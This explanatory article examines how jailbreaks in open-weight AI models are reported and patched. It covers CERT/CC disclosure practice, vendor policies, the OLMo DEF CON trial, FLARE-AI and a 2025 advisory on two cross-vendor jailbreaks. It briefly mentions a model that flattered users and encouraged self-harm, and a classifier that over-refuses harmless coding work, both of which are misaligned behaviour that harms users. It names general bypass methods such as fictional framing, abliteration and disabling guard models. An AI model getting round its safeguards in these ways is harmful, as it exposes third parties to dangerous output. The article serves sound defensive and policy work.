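# How open-weight model communities share and patch jailbreak vulnerabilities

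## Open-weight models, jailbreaks and software-style patching

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, the public can download, run and alter. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have all released such models. Like models that companies keep on their own servers, open-weight models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce output its safeguards should have prevented. Researchers who find jailbreaks have borrowed their vocabulary and much of their etiquette from software security, where the finder of a bug tells the maker privately, the maker fixes it, and users install the fix. This routine only partly suits open-weight models, because the developer (the organisation that trained and first released the model) cannot access the copies on other people's machines.

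### Weights and safeguards

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. To use the model, someone has to load the weights onto a computer and run a program that uses them to turn a user's text into a reply. Anthropic and its cloud partners do this for Claude, a closed model, so users only exchange text with a server. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model themselves. Open weights differ from open source, which refers to published program code, though some models, including Moonshot's Kimi, are both, as CBS News notes in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

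Safeguards can be built into a model's weights or added around them. In refusal training, the developer gives the model many examples of harmful requests paired with the reply it should give, usually a polite refusal, and adjusts the weights until the model produces such replies by itself. This behaviour comes with the weights file, unlike external safeguards such as account checks, traffic monitoring and guard models, which are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre making the same distinction between refusal training and auxiliary classifiers.

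An open-weight model keeps its refusal training after it is downloaded, and this training is what a jailbreak has to get past. A developer may also publish a guard model alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone", which is about right for external safeguards.

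### Jailbreaking a model and changing it

A jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker writes a message that leads the model to treat a forbidden request as a permitted one, for example by wrapping it in fiction, disguising the wording or approaching it gradually over a long conversation. Such messages can succeed because the model learned to refuse from examples, and an input unlike those examples may not trigger a refusal. The effect ends with the conversation, and the model will still refuse the next user who makes a plain harmful request. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests, not just one.

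Fine-tuning and abliteration change the model itself. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of new examples, usually for harmless purposes such as adapting a model to a hospital's paperwork. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe at release, and they hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Abliteration, a name that combines "ablation" and "obliteration", edits the weights directly so that the model no longer refuses. Abliterated copies circulate openly, and someone who has one does not need a jailbreak.

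A developer can study a jailbreak and train the next version of the model to resist it, but can't prevent people who download the model from changing its weights.

### The parties

Software security has settled names for the people involved in reporting and fixing a vulnerability. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the finder, who discovers the vulnerability; the reporter, who tells the vendor about it; the vendor, who maintains the product; the deployer, who must install the fix; and the coordinator, who relays information among the others.

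For open-weight models, the developer fills the role of the software vendor, and the operator, meaning whoever runs a copy and controls its settings, fills the role of the deployer. There are several intermediaries between them. A hub such as Hugging Face stores and distributes model files. A host runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access, so it acts as the operator for customers who never handle the model files. Makers of derivatives fine-tune, merge, compress or edit a model and publish the result. The finder of a jailbreak may be an academic, an employee of a security company or a hobbyist.

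The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988 and now handles AI vulnerabilities too. According to the university's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, CERT/CC staff and a sister team for AI incidents review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators.

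Derivatives complicate patching. Householder and colleagues describe a "vertical" supply chain, in which one vendor writes the fix and many others must then build it into their own products, as happens with a shared software library. Derivatives form a chain of this kind, but it is hard to trace because, as Casper and colleagues write, there are many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions. Fixes are also harder to apply. A company that uses a software library can usually swap in the corrected version, but the maker of a derivative has altered the same weights that the developer's fix would replace, and would have to repeat the alteration on the new release.

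No single body represents the open-weight community. It includes developers, volunteers, companies and academics who meet on hubs, in code repositories and in chat groups, and nobody keeps a register of who runs which model. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out to design a common form for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, coordinators, keepers of incident databases, bug-bounty companies and universities. They use "flaw" more broadly than "vulnerability", to mean any behaviour that lets someone breach a stated or implied policy on safety or security. They found that recipients of a report do not pass it on by default, so a researcher whose jailbreak affects several models has to write to each affected party. Many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

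### The ordinary sequence for a software bug

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a vulnerability privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes who does what at each phase. For one bug in one product, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. *Private report.* The finder writes down which versions have the bug, how to reproduce it and what harm it could do, and sends this to the vendor. If the vendor is hard to reach, or the bug affects several vendors, a coordinator can step in. The vendor reproduces the bug and decides how urgent it is.
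2. *Embargo.* Those who know keep the matter to themselves while the vendor works. A leak becomes likelier the longer this lasts and the more people take part.
3. *Fix.* The vendor writes and tests a patch, and the reporter confirms that it works. Failing a patch, the vendor or coordinator devises a workaround.
4. *Advisory.* The parties publish an account of the bug and of what to do about it.
5. *Installation.* Deployers read the advisory, weigh it against their other work, test the patch and install it.

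Householder and colleagues distinguish a product, such as Windows 10, from its instances, such as a server running Windows 10. The first four steps repair the product, but each instance stays vulnerable until somebody carries out the fifth. The time this takes varies widely. A cloud provider controls all its instances and can sometimes patch every one within minutes of the code being finished. Many cars, medical devices and industrial sensors need a visit from a technician, and others cannot receive updates at all.

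The sequence also assumes that deployers and adversaries are on opposite sides. In CERT/CC's account, adversaries' goals conflict with those of developers, deployers and users. The embargo keeps information from adversaries until deployers have a remedy, which deployers have good reason to use because they are among those under attack.

### The same sequence for a jailbreak

Researchers can privately report a jailbreak on a hosted model, as they would a software vulnerability, if the developer accepts such reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which is mainly about the companies with the most advanced models, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows of it. However, they note that software researchers traditionally kept silent for a few months, whereas some AI companies' reward programmes demand silence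 indefinitely.

Fixing a jailbreak differs even more from patching software, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. CERT/CC acknowledges in *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* that in AI it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability might mean. An early report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that patches for machine-learning systems are often only partial and either expensive or significantly harmful to performance.

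A case from the summer of 2026 supports at least the warning about performance. Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to supply an exploit. The US government responded with export controls on 12 June. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the company played down the jailbreak but prepared a new version with an improved safety classifier. Access returned on 1 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the new classifier rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

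Anthropic switched the model off, changed the system around it and switched it back on, so its customers had nothing to install.

In 2026 Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model that users can download, and obtained dangerous material on weapons and cyberattacks. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and received no reply, so the sequence failed at the first step. Unresponsive vendors are a familiar problem in ordinary software too, and the CERT guides advise on how to deal with them. But even if Moonshot had replied within an hour, the case would still have differed from the software pattern at the fifth step.

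If the company had trained a more resistant version and published it on the hub with an advisory, hosts and businesses could have switched to it, but existing copies of the old version would have kept working. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Withdrawing a model from service can make it much less accessible, but there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

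When a model runs on a private machine, its developer also can't check the traffic for evidence that attackers are already exploiting a bug, as a company that hosts its own model can. Householder and colleagues treat such evidence as a reason to speed up disclosure.

### Who runs the copy

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) can still work when users download their own copies. Like the developers of open-weight models, maintainers of open-source programs cannot change those copies remotely, yet CVD is an established routine for them. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* takes maintainers through receiving reports, developing a patch in private and drawing up an embargo list. Maintainers then depend on users to install the patch, which users have a motive to do because the bug exposes them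 to attack.

Some operators of open-weight models are in that position. A furniture shop might run its customer chatbot on a downloaded model, and a stranger might use a jailbreak to make the bot write something dangerous under the shop's name. The shop would want the fix, and could move to a newer version of the model, put a guard model in front of the chatbot or narrow what the bot will discuss. It may do this late or badly because, as CERT/CC observes, a system that depends on a third party's model can be difficult to update. An advisory will still help. CSET expected responsibility for defence to shift from vendors towards users, and urged that disclosures inform users and security managers as well as vendors, which is sensible for a shop like this one.

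When someone runs the same weights on a private laptop and uses the same jailbreak to get help with something the developer forbids, the attacker is also the operator. Householder and colleagues count individual users among deployers, and they expect deployers to learn of a fix, test it and install it. This deployer will not install the fix, because it would remove the output they want. They can keep the old file and turn off any guard model that came with it. If the jailbreak proves unreliable, they can fine-tune the model or look for an abliterated copy.

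Even the definition of a vulnerability is hard to apply here. Householder and colleagues define it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a stated or implied security policy. The shop and the developer both have a policy against what the stranger did. On the laptop, only the developer has such a policy, and the person in control of the machine does not share it. A researcher's report may look identical in the two cases, with the same model version, input and output, and it would not show whether the people running that version want the problem fixed.

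Some people have legitimate reasons to decline a fix. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. An operator doing such work has good reason to keep an older, more permissive version, particularly if the newer one refuses more harmless requests, as the repaired Fable 5 does. The developer cannot remotely distinguish this operator from the owner of the laptop.

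The difference between the two operators also matters to a public dispute. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought it at least as likely that they make it harder. The letter seems right about discovery, since anyone can test a downloaded model without the developer's permission and without signing away the right to publish. It is right about remediation in the case of the furniture shop, but any remedy on the laptop needs the consent of the person misusing the model.

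## Where a jailbreak can be reported

To report a jailbreak in an open-weight model to its developer, a person needs a contact address. The developer also has to consider jailbreaks worth reporting, and many AI companies do not. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for reporting channels at 264 AI vendors and read the policies they found.

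### What AI companies accept

Piao and colleagues took their sample from the market-research firm Gartner's lists for corporate buyers, which cover nine categories of AI product. To find each company's policy on reporting vulnerabilities, they checked bug-bounty platforms, the standard file that websites use to publish security contacts, and search engines, and then the company's own website. They found no channel for reporting a vulnerability of any kind at 96 companies (36%). A further 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The rest gave only an email address or something similar. The policies of 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks.

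The researchers then sorted the companies by how they treat reports about AI, classing 46 as proactive, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. Of the proactive companies, nine invite AI reports and explain what they want, 29 add AI products or types of attack to an existing list, and eight decline to treat AI flaws as security bugs but offer another address for them. The silent companies take bug reports but don't mention AI. Of these, 49 use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, whose submission form now includes AI categories, so a researcher can file a jailbreak there without knowing whether the company will consider it. Of the restrictive companies, 96 have no reporting channel and seven refuse AI reports outright.

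The paper's 66 "self-hosted" vendors are silent companies that publish their policy on their own website instead of on a bounty platform. Piao and colleagues did not compare developers of downloadable models with companies that keep their models on their own servers, so their figures don't show which are easier to reach. They found that companies supplying models do better than the rest, with only 8% lacking a reporting channel and 48% mentioning AI. But lists drawn up for corporate buyers are unlikely to include the volunteers who publish many of the derivatives on Hugging Face.

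Even the companies that discuss AI in their policies mostly do not want reports of jailbreaks. Only 11 policies mention jailbreaks, and eight of those exclude them.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
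| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept reports of flaws that expose customer data or the company's intellectual property, but are much less willing to accept reports about what a model writes. Some make an exception for jailbreaks with a conventional security consequence, such as letting an attacker run code on the company's machines.

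Few companies have a channel for reporting the kinds of failure recorded most often in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Piao and colleagues also examined about 320 entries in the database that involved companies in their sample, and 47% concerned exposure to toxic content or false or misleading information. The database relies heavily on press reports, so it probably overstates the share of newsworthy failures.

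In the policy that Piao and colleagues quote, Google justifies leaving jailbreaks out of its bug bounty by arguing that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that "fully mitigating may be completely infeasible". The argument about sessions makes sense for a bug bounty, which is usually meant to stop one person from attacking another's account. It is weaker for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session.

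Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Google also holds that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Their argument is more convincing for a hosted model, where the developer can add the defence itself, than for a downloaded one.

### What individual developers offer

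Piao's study covers policies up to August 2025, and some developers have since changed their terms. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The table gives the terms they describe for three companies that release open-weight models, with Anthropic's two programmes for comparison. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

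| Developer | Channel | Are jailbreaks in scope? | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Bounty programme for accepted applicants | Yes, for CBRN | Agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
| Google (Gemma) | Vulnerability programme; feedback buttons and a legal form in its products | Not in the vulnerability programme | Not applicable |
| Meta (Llama) | Vulnerability programme | No | Not applicable |
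| Anthropic, CBRN | Bounty programme for accepted applicants | Yes | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber | Unpaid programme open to anyone, for Claude Fable 5 | Yes | No agreement; publication after coordinating the date |

Most of the models that Barton-Cooper and Gleave discuss are hosted, so a researcher can't assume that these programmes also cover gpt-oss, Gemma or Llama. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi also release open-weight models, but neither this comparison nor the survey of 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues did for FLARE-AI includes them. Mindgard did send Moonshot a report, but got no answer.

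Longpre and colleagues found that the Anthropic and Google forms and one of OpenAI's two forms allow public disclosure, which seems to contradict the table. They probably surveyed the companies' general security forms, whereas the strict agreements apply to the separate bounty programmes for jailbreaks. A researcher who finds a leaking server may therefore be freer to write about it than one who finds a way past the safeguards on weapons.

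Anthropic's cyber programme is evidence that a developer can take jailbreak reports without demanding permanent silence. Participants may also send the same jailbreak to other affected companies, which the agreements for the CBRN programmes do not clearly permit. Anthropic set up the cyber programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave plausibly infer from this timing that outside pressure explains the difference.

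### Official advice and researchers' complaints

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published joint advice on programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses, in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. They started with the NCSC's existing toolkit for software vulnerabilities and considered how much of it would apply to AI safeguards. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the two bodies distinguish bounty programmes, which pay for bypasses, from disclosure programmes, which only receive them. The two bodies also drew on AISI's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

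Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three of the two agencies' principles. A programme should have a clearly defined scope, so participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with any weaknesses before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance by having unique identifiers. The agencies added that a developer needs mature security and disclosure practices first, or it may mishandle reports, and that sorting reports can be expensive.

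Researchers describe channels that fall well short of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons and received no acknowledgement and no way to track their report. The buttons let a user mark a single reply as unsafe but not describe a method, so they would be of little use for reporting a universal jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the email address that SpaceXAI gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

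Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, and he has better access than most. He says companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and don't guarantee to act on them. Both men would benefit if people who report jailbreaks were treated better, and their evidence is largely their own experience. Still, the unanswered email to SpaceXAI resembles Mindgard's experience with Moonshot.

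Companies may leave reports unanswered for several reasons, including the cost of sorting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company may also not want a written record of a danger it knew about, because people suing it later could use the record to show negligence. Legal scholars raised this concern in 2024, but there is no direct evidence that it explains any particular unanswered report.

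Researchers may also hesitate to report a jailbreak because probing a hosted model for harmful output usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and a report can mean admitting to that. Some companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in only 18% of the others. However, if jailbreaks are out of scope, the promise may not clearly cover someone who reports one.

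The British advice leaves the dispute over confidentiality unresolved. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC and AISI said more research is needed on how public such programmes should be. They also asked how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model is deployed, which developers of open-weight models normally don't know.

### Judging a report against the model card

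Some of the disagreement comes from the lack of a shared standard for what a model is supposed to do. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes using the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model and its uses. The card would state the model's intent (its purpose and how well it should perform) and its scope (its limits and the known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year). The paper defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the stated intent and scope. This definition depends more on the developer's documentation than Longpre's, which also covers implied policies.

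A finder would submit a set of inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that these contradict the card. The developer would check whether the samples support the argument and then whether the behaviour is really outside the stated intent. It could reject the report as out of scope or statistically weak, or ask for more data. The finder could appeal against a rejection to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data without sharing it with the finder. Software researchers whose reports a vendor rejects often have to go public to get recognition. Cattell and colleagues want to avoid this for AI, where an accusation of bias, for example, may itself rest on a biased choice of samples.

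The statistical test is there because everyone expects models to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is of little use but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. The same reasoning would favour a report of a universal jailbreak over a screenshot of one bad reply, although Cattell and colleagues allow that some outputs are so unacceptable that a single instance is enough.

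The scheme suits open-weight models in one respect. A developer that can't change the copies on other people's computers can still correct its description of the model, and a business choosing a model can read that description. The drawback is that the developer writes the standard by which others will judge it, so a developer that promises nothing would have few reportable flaws. One example scope statement from Cattell and colleagues describes a language model with no protections and puts prompt injection out of scope. They contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with the one for an early Mistral model, which Mistral meant others to fine-tune and build into larger systems, and call Mistral's card too sparse and incomplete for their process.

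They try to limit this problem with a "common use" clause. If enough people used a model for something its card doesn't mention, that use would come into scope and flaws in it would become reportable. The threshold could be a share of users or a number of deployments. Open-weight models have no register of operators, so it would be hard to tell when either threshold had been met.

### The OLMo trial at DEF CON

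The scheme had a public trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The trial used OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes more about its models than most developers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. Cattell and Ghosh are among the co-authors, so the paper is partly the designers' own account.

Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The organisers had written unachievable claims into OLMo's model card to give participants plenty to contradict. The card described OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model, and WildGuard, its guard model, as a barrier against harmful uses. Participants sent prompts through an interface that logged every exchange, so no one could hide failed attempts. They then wrote reports arguing that their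 results contradicted the card.

A panel of staff from Ai2 and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports. They considered whether a problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. Volunteer ombudspeople helped participants improve reports that the panel had sent back. The panel rejected most submissions at the first stage, usually because a participant had shown one example of a known weakness instead of a systematic failure.

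Jailbreaks caused the most trouble. Many participants were used to software security, where one working exploit proves that a vulnerability exists, so they submitted single prompts that had got past WildGuard. On the first day, the panel introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 reward for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, and they submitted so many for the $50 reward that the panel stopped paying for single-prompt jailbreaks by the end of the day. After that, a jailbreak had to demonstrate a more general failure and compete for the $500 reward.

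McGregor and colleagues follow one security engineer through these changes. He was frustrated when the panel rejected his first prompts, encouraged by the $50 payments, and frustrated again when they stopped. He then documented broader failures and earned $2,350 in total, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. The researchers think he would have given up without the small payments, and recommend rewarding single examples within limits.

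Processing the reports also revealed a mistake in the set-up. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the organisers' software sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, rather than returning a fixed refusal itself. OLMo did not always follow those instructions, so the system was more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the panel had expected. The participants had no way of knowing about the mistake. An operator could easily make a similar one with any downloaded model and guard. A developer receiving a jailbreak report therefore needs to know how the copy was set up, because the weakness may lie in the operator's configuration rather than the weights.

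Computer scientists could not assess some reports by themselves. The panel had to decide whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and whether a request was harmful when that depended on the user's purpose. Material that is illegal in one country may also be acceptable in another. McGregor and colleagues conclude that a developer with nobody qualified to judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use. Following this advice might lead smaller open-weight developers to prohibit many uses.

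The panel paid for evidence that Ai2 should change OLMo's documentation, and in this trial the fix was an edit to the model card. For example, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. Ai2 added a statement that the model was not for legal advice. The authors believe this makes harm much less likely among responsible users, but they did not measure it, and the statement only affects people who read the card and choose to follow it.

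It does nothing to stop jailbreaks, because the people who use them already know that the developer forbids what they are doing. Participants in the event found jailbreaks that Ai2 had not accounted for, and McGregor and colleagues expected these findings to improve the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard. The reports had therefore reached the right people, but the copies of OLMo already in use were as easy to jailbreak as before.

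### One form for many recipients

The OLMo trial involved one developer, whose staff were in the room. A researcher who needs to notify several organisations usually has to fill out a different form for each. The open-source FLARE-AI is meant to replace these forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems before designing it.

Four of the 12 reporting channels belong to developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google) and take reports only about the developer's own systems. The other eight cover any company's AI. They include security bodies (such as CERT/CC), several incident databases, Mozilla's bounty service 0DIN, and an OECD framework that has no public form yet. In principle, a researcher who gets no reply from an open-weight developer can report the jailbreak elsewhere.

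The systems differ greatly in what they ask for. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations. Most record little more about the model than its name, although developers told the researchers that they also need its version and the product or service through which the finder accessed it. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, which recipients consider critical for deciding what to deal with first.

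Someone using FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The answers about harm and bad intentions determine which of four types of report the person writes: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A jailbreak a researcher finds in testing would normally count as a vulnerability. If the person answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, the tool stops the ordinary submission and directs them to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending such evidence can be a crime. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

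The rest of the form adapts to these answers. It has up to 30 fields, about six of them required. This is a compromise between researchers, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted detail. The optional fields include steps for reproducing the flaw, supporting evidence and the finder's plans for publication. When the finder selects a model, the tool shows the usage policies that the flaw may violate.

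FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so software can read it. A version called JSON-LD also links related items, such as a model and its developer. Recipients can convert the file into the formats they already use, including those of CERT/CC and public vulnerability databases. The tool suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw, and the finder chooses among dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The tool then sends the report to each chosen recipient by email or through a direct connection between computer systems. Finders can also download the file and send it themselves. By default, the tool keeps no copy.

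This should save researchers a lot of typing, but some of the security researchers the team consulted warned that the design could let near-identical reports, with small changes to the prompts, flood the system, much as the $50 jailbreaks did at DEF CON. Longpre and colleagues have tested early versions with researchers who reported flaws they had already found, but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the project but point out that it depends on developers choosing to take part.

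Its coverage of the open-weight community is uneven. The consultation was mainly North American and European. The participating developers were Hugging Face, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, so none of the Chinese companies that release open-weight models contributed to the design.

Longpre and colleagues also leave to future work the flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning. Routing currently starts from the model the finder names. If that model is a renamed derivative, the developer of the original and the makers of other derivatives may not hear about a jailbreak that also works on their models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, pointed out the same gap after the US government evaluated the cyber abilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. It argued that guidance on accepting reports now has to account for fine-tuned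 copies that nobody controls.

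## Coordinating a jailbreak that works on many developers' models

A jailbreak found in one company's model often works on other companies' models. By March 2025, two people had each reported a jailbreak to CERT/CC, the coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University. Together, the jailbreaks affected chat services from eight companies. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), both worked on multiple models with almost identical wording, which CERT/CC took as a sign of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems".

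### Why models share weaknesses

CERT/CC did not say what the weakness was, but a likely cause is that developers teach refusal in similar ways. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, explains that a model learns only an approximate boundary between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. Better training data can make this boundary more accurate, but no model gets it right for every input. If several developers train on similar examples, their models will probably misjudge some of the same inputs. The overlap is only partial, since CERT/CC listed Meta's assistant as vulnerable to only one of the two jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

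Products can also share a weakness because they run on the same model. Carnegie Mellon University warns that a flaw in one model could recur in dozens of products built on the same technology. This resembles a bug in a shared software library, and *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) gives such libraries as the reason so many of CERT/CC's cases now involve several vendors. But a single upstream fix, like one from a library's maintainer, would not have worked for the 2025 jailbreaks. Microsoft's Copilot relied mainly on OpenAI's models, but the other companies had trained their own, so each needed a separate fix.

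A private fix by one company would therefore have solved only a small part of the problem. Attackers could have switched to another service, whose developer would not have known to prepare. If the finder had then assumed the problem was fixed and published the jailbreak, the other developers' models would all have been exposed at once. Some bug-bounty agreements make this more likely by leaving it unclear whether a finder may warn a second company.

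Open-weight models make this worse. Attackers can misuse old copies that a fix doesn't reach, and they can also inspect the weights to develop new jailbreaks. Hayum writes that closed models used to be harder to jailbreak because attackers couldn't inspect their weights. Closed models' advantage has since shrunk. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published an automated jailbreaking method that needs only the model's replies.

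### The 2025 advisory

CERT/CC described the two jailbreaks in advisory VU#667211. One, which its finder named Inception, relied on fictional framing, and the other on asking the model about replies it should not give. Either could get a model to produce material on drugs, weapons, phishing and malware. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity but thought the risk of an attack was higher because they worked on so many systems.

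It notified five companies on 6 March 2025 and published on 25 April, 50 days later. It notified Meta and X partway through that period.

| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Jailbreaks listed in the text | Status in the vendor table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | Both | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Both | Not affected by Inception; unknown for the other |
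| Google | 6 March | 50 | Both | Unknown |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | Both | Unknown |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Both | Unknown |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Inception only | Unknown |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | Both | Unknown |
| Microsoft | No entry | No entry | Both | No entry |

X had about a third as much time as OpenAI. CERT/CC gave no reason for the gaps, though it may have needed time to confirm that the jailbreaks worked on each service or to find the right contact. Microsoft has no entry in the vendor table, so readers can't tell whether CERT/CC notified it separately.

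CERT/CC published a statement from only one company, DeepSeek. Three weeks after the first notice, DeepSeek responded to an example in which its model had seemed to reveal internal parameters and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). DeepSeek said that the model had made these up and that no information had leaked. It called the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

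The advisory's text lists DeepSeek as affected by Inception, but its vendor table marks DeepSeek "Not Affected". The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek accepted that the jailbreak worked but, like the many companies whose reporting policies exclude jailbreaks, did not count it as a vulnerability. Someone who checked only the table would conclude that DeepSeek's model had resisted the jailbreak, which DeepSeek never claimed.

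In the advisory's one-sentence section on solutions, CERT/CC reports that various affected vendors had provided statements and "altered services to prevent the jailbreak". But in the vendor table, six of the seven companies have no statement and the seventh promises only future improvements. Some companies may have told CERT/CC about their changes privately, but readers still can't find out which services changed, what the companies altered or whether anyone repeated the tests afterwards.

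DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral had all released open-weight models by the time of the CERT/CC advisory, but it listed chat services without giving model versions. A company can change its service by adding a filter or rewriting the system prompt, but neither change reaches people who downloaded the model. A business running a DeepSeek model on its own server could not have learned from the advisory whether its copy was vulnerable. It would have been wise to assume so, since the jailbreak had worked on DeepSeek's own service, but CERT/CC gave no advice for such operators.

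CERT/CC published even though most of the companies had supplied no statement. Some bounty programmes use permanent confidentiality agreements, under which a single company could have prevented publication.

### How CERT/CC handles AI reports

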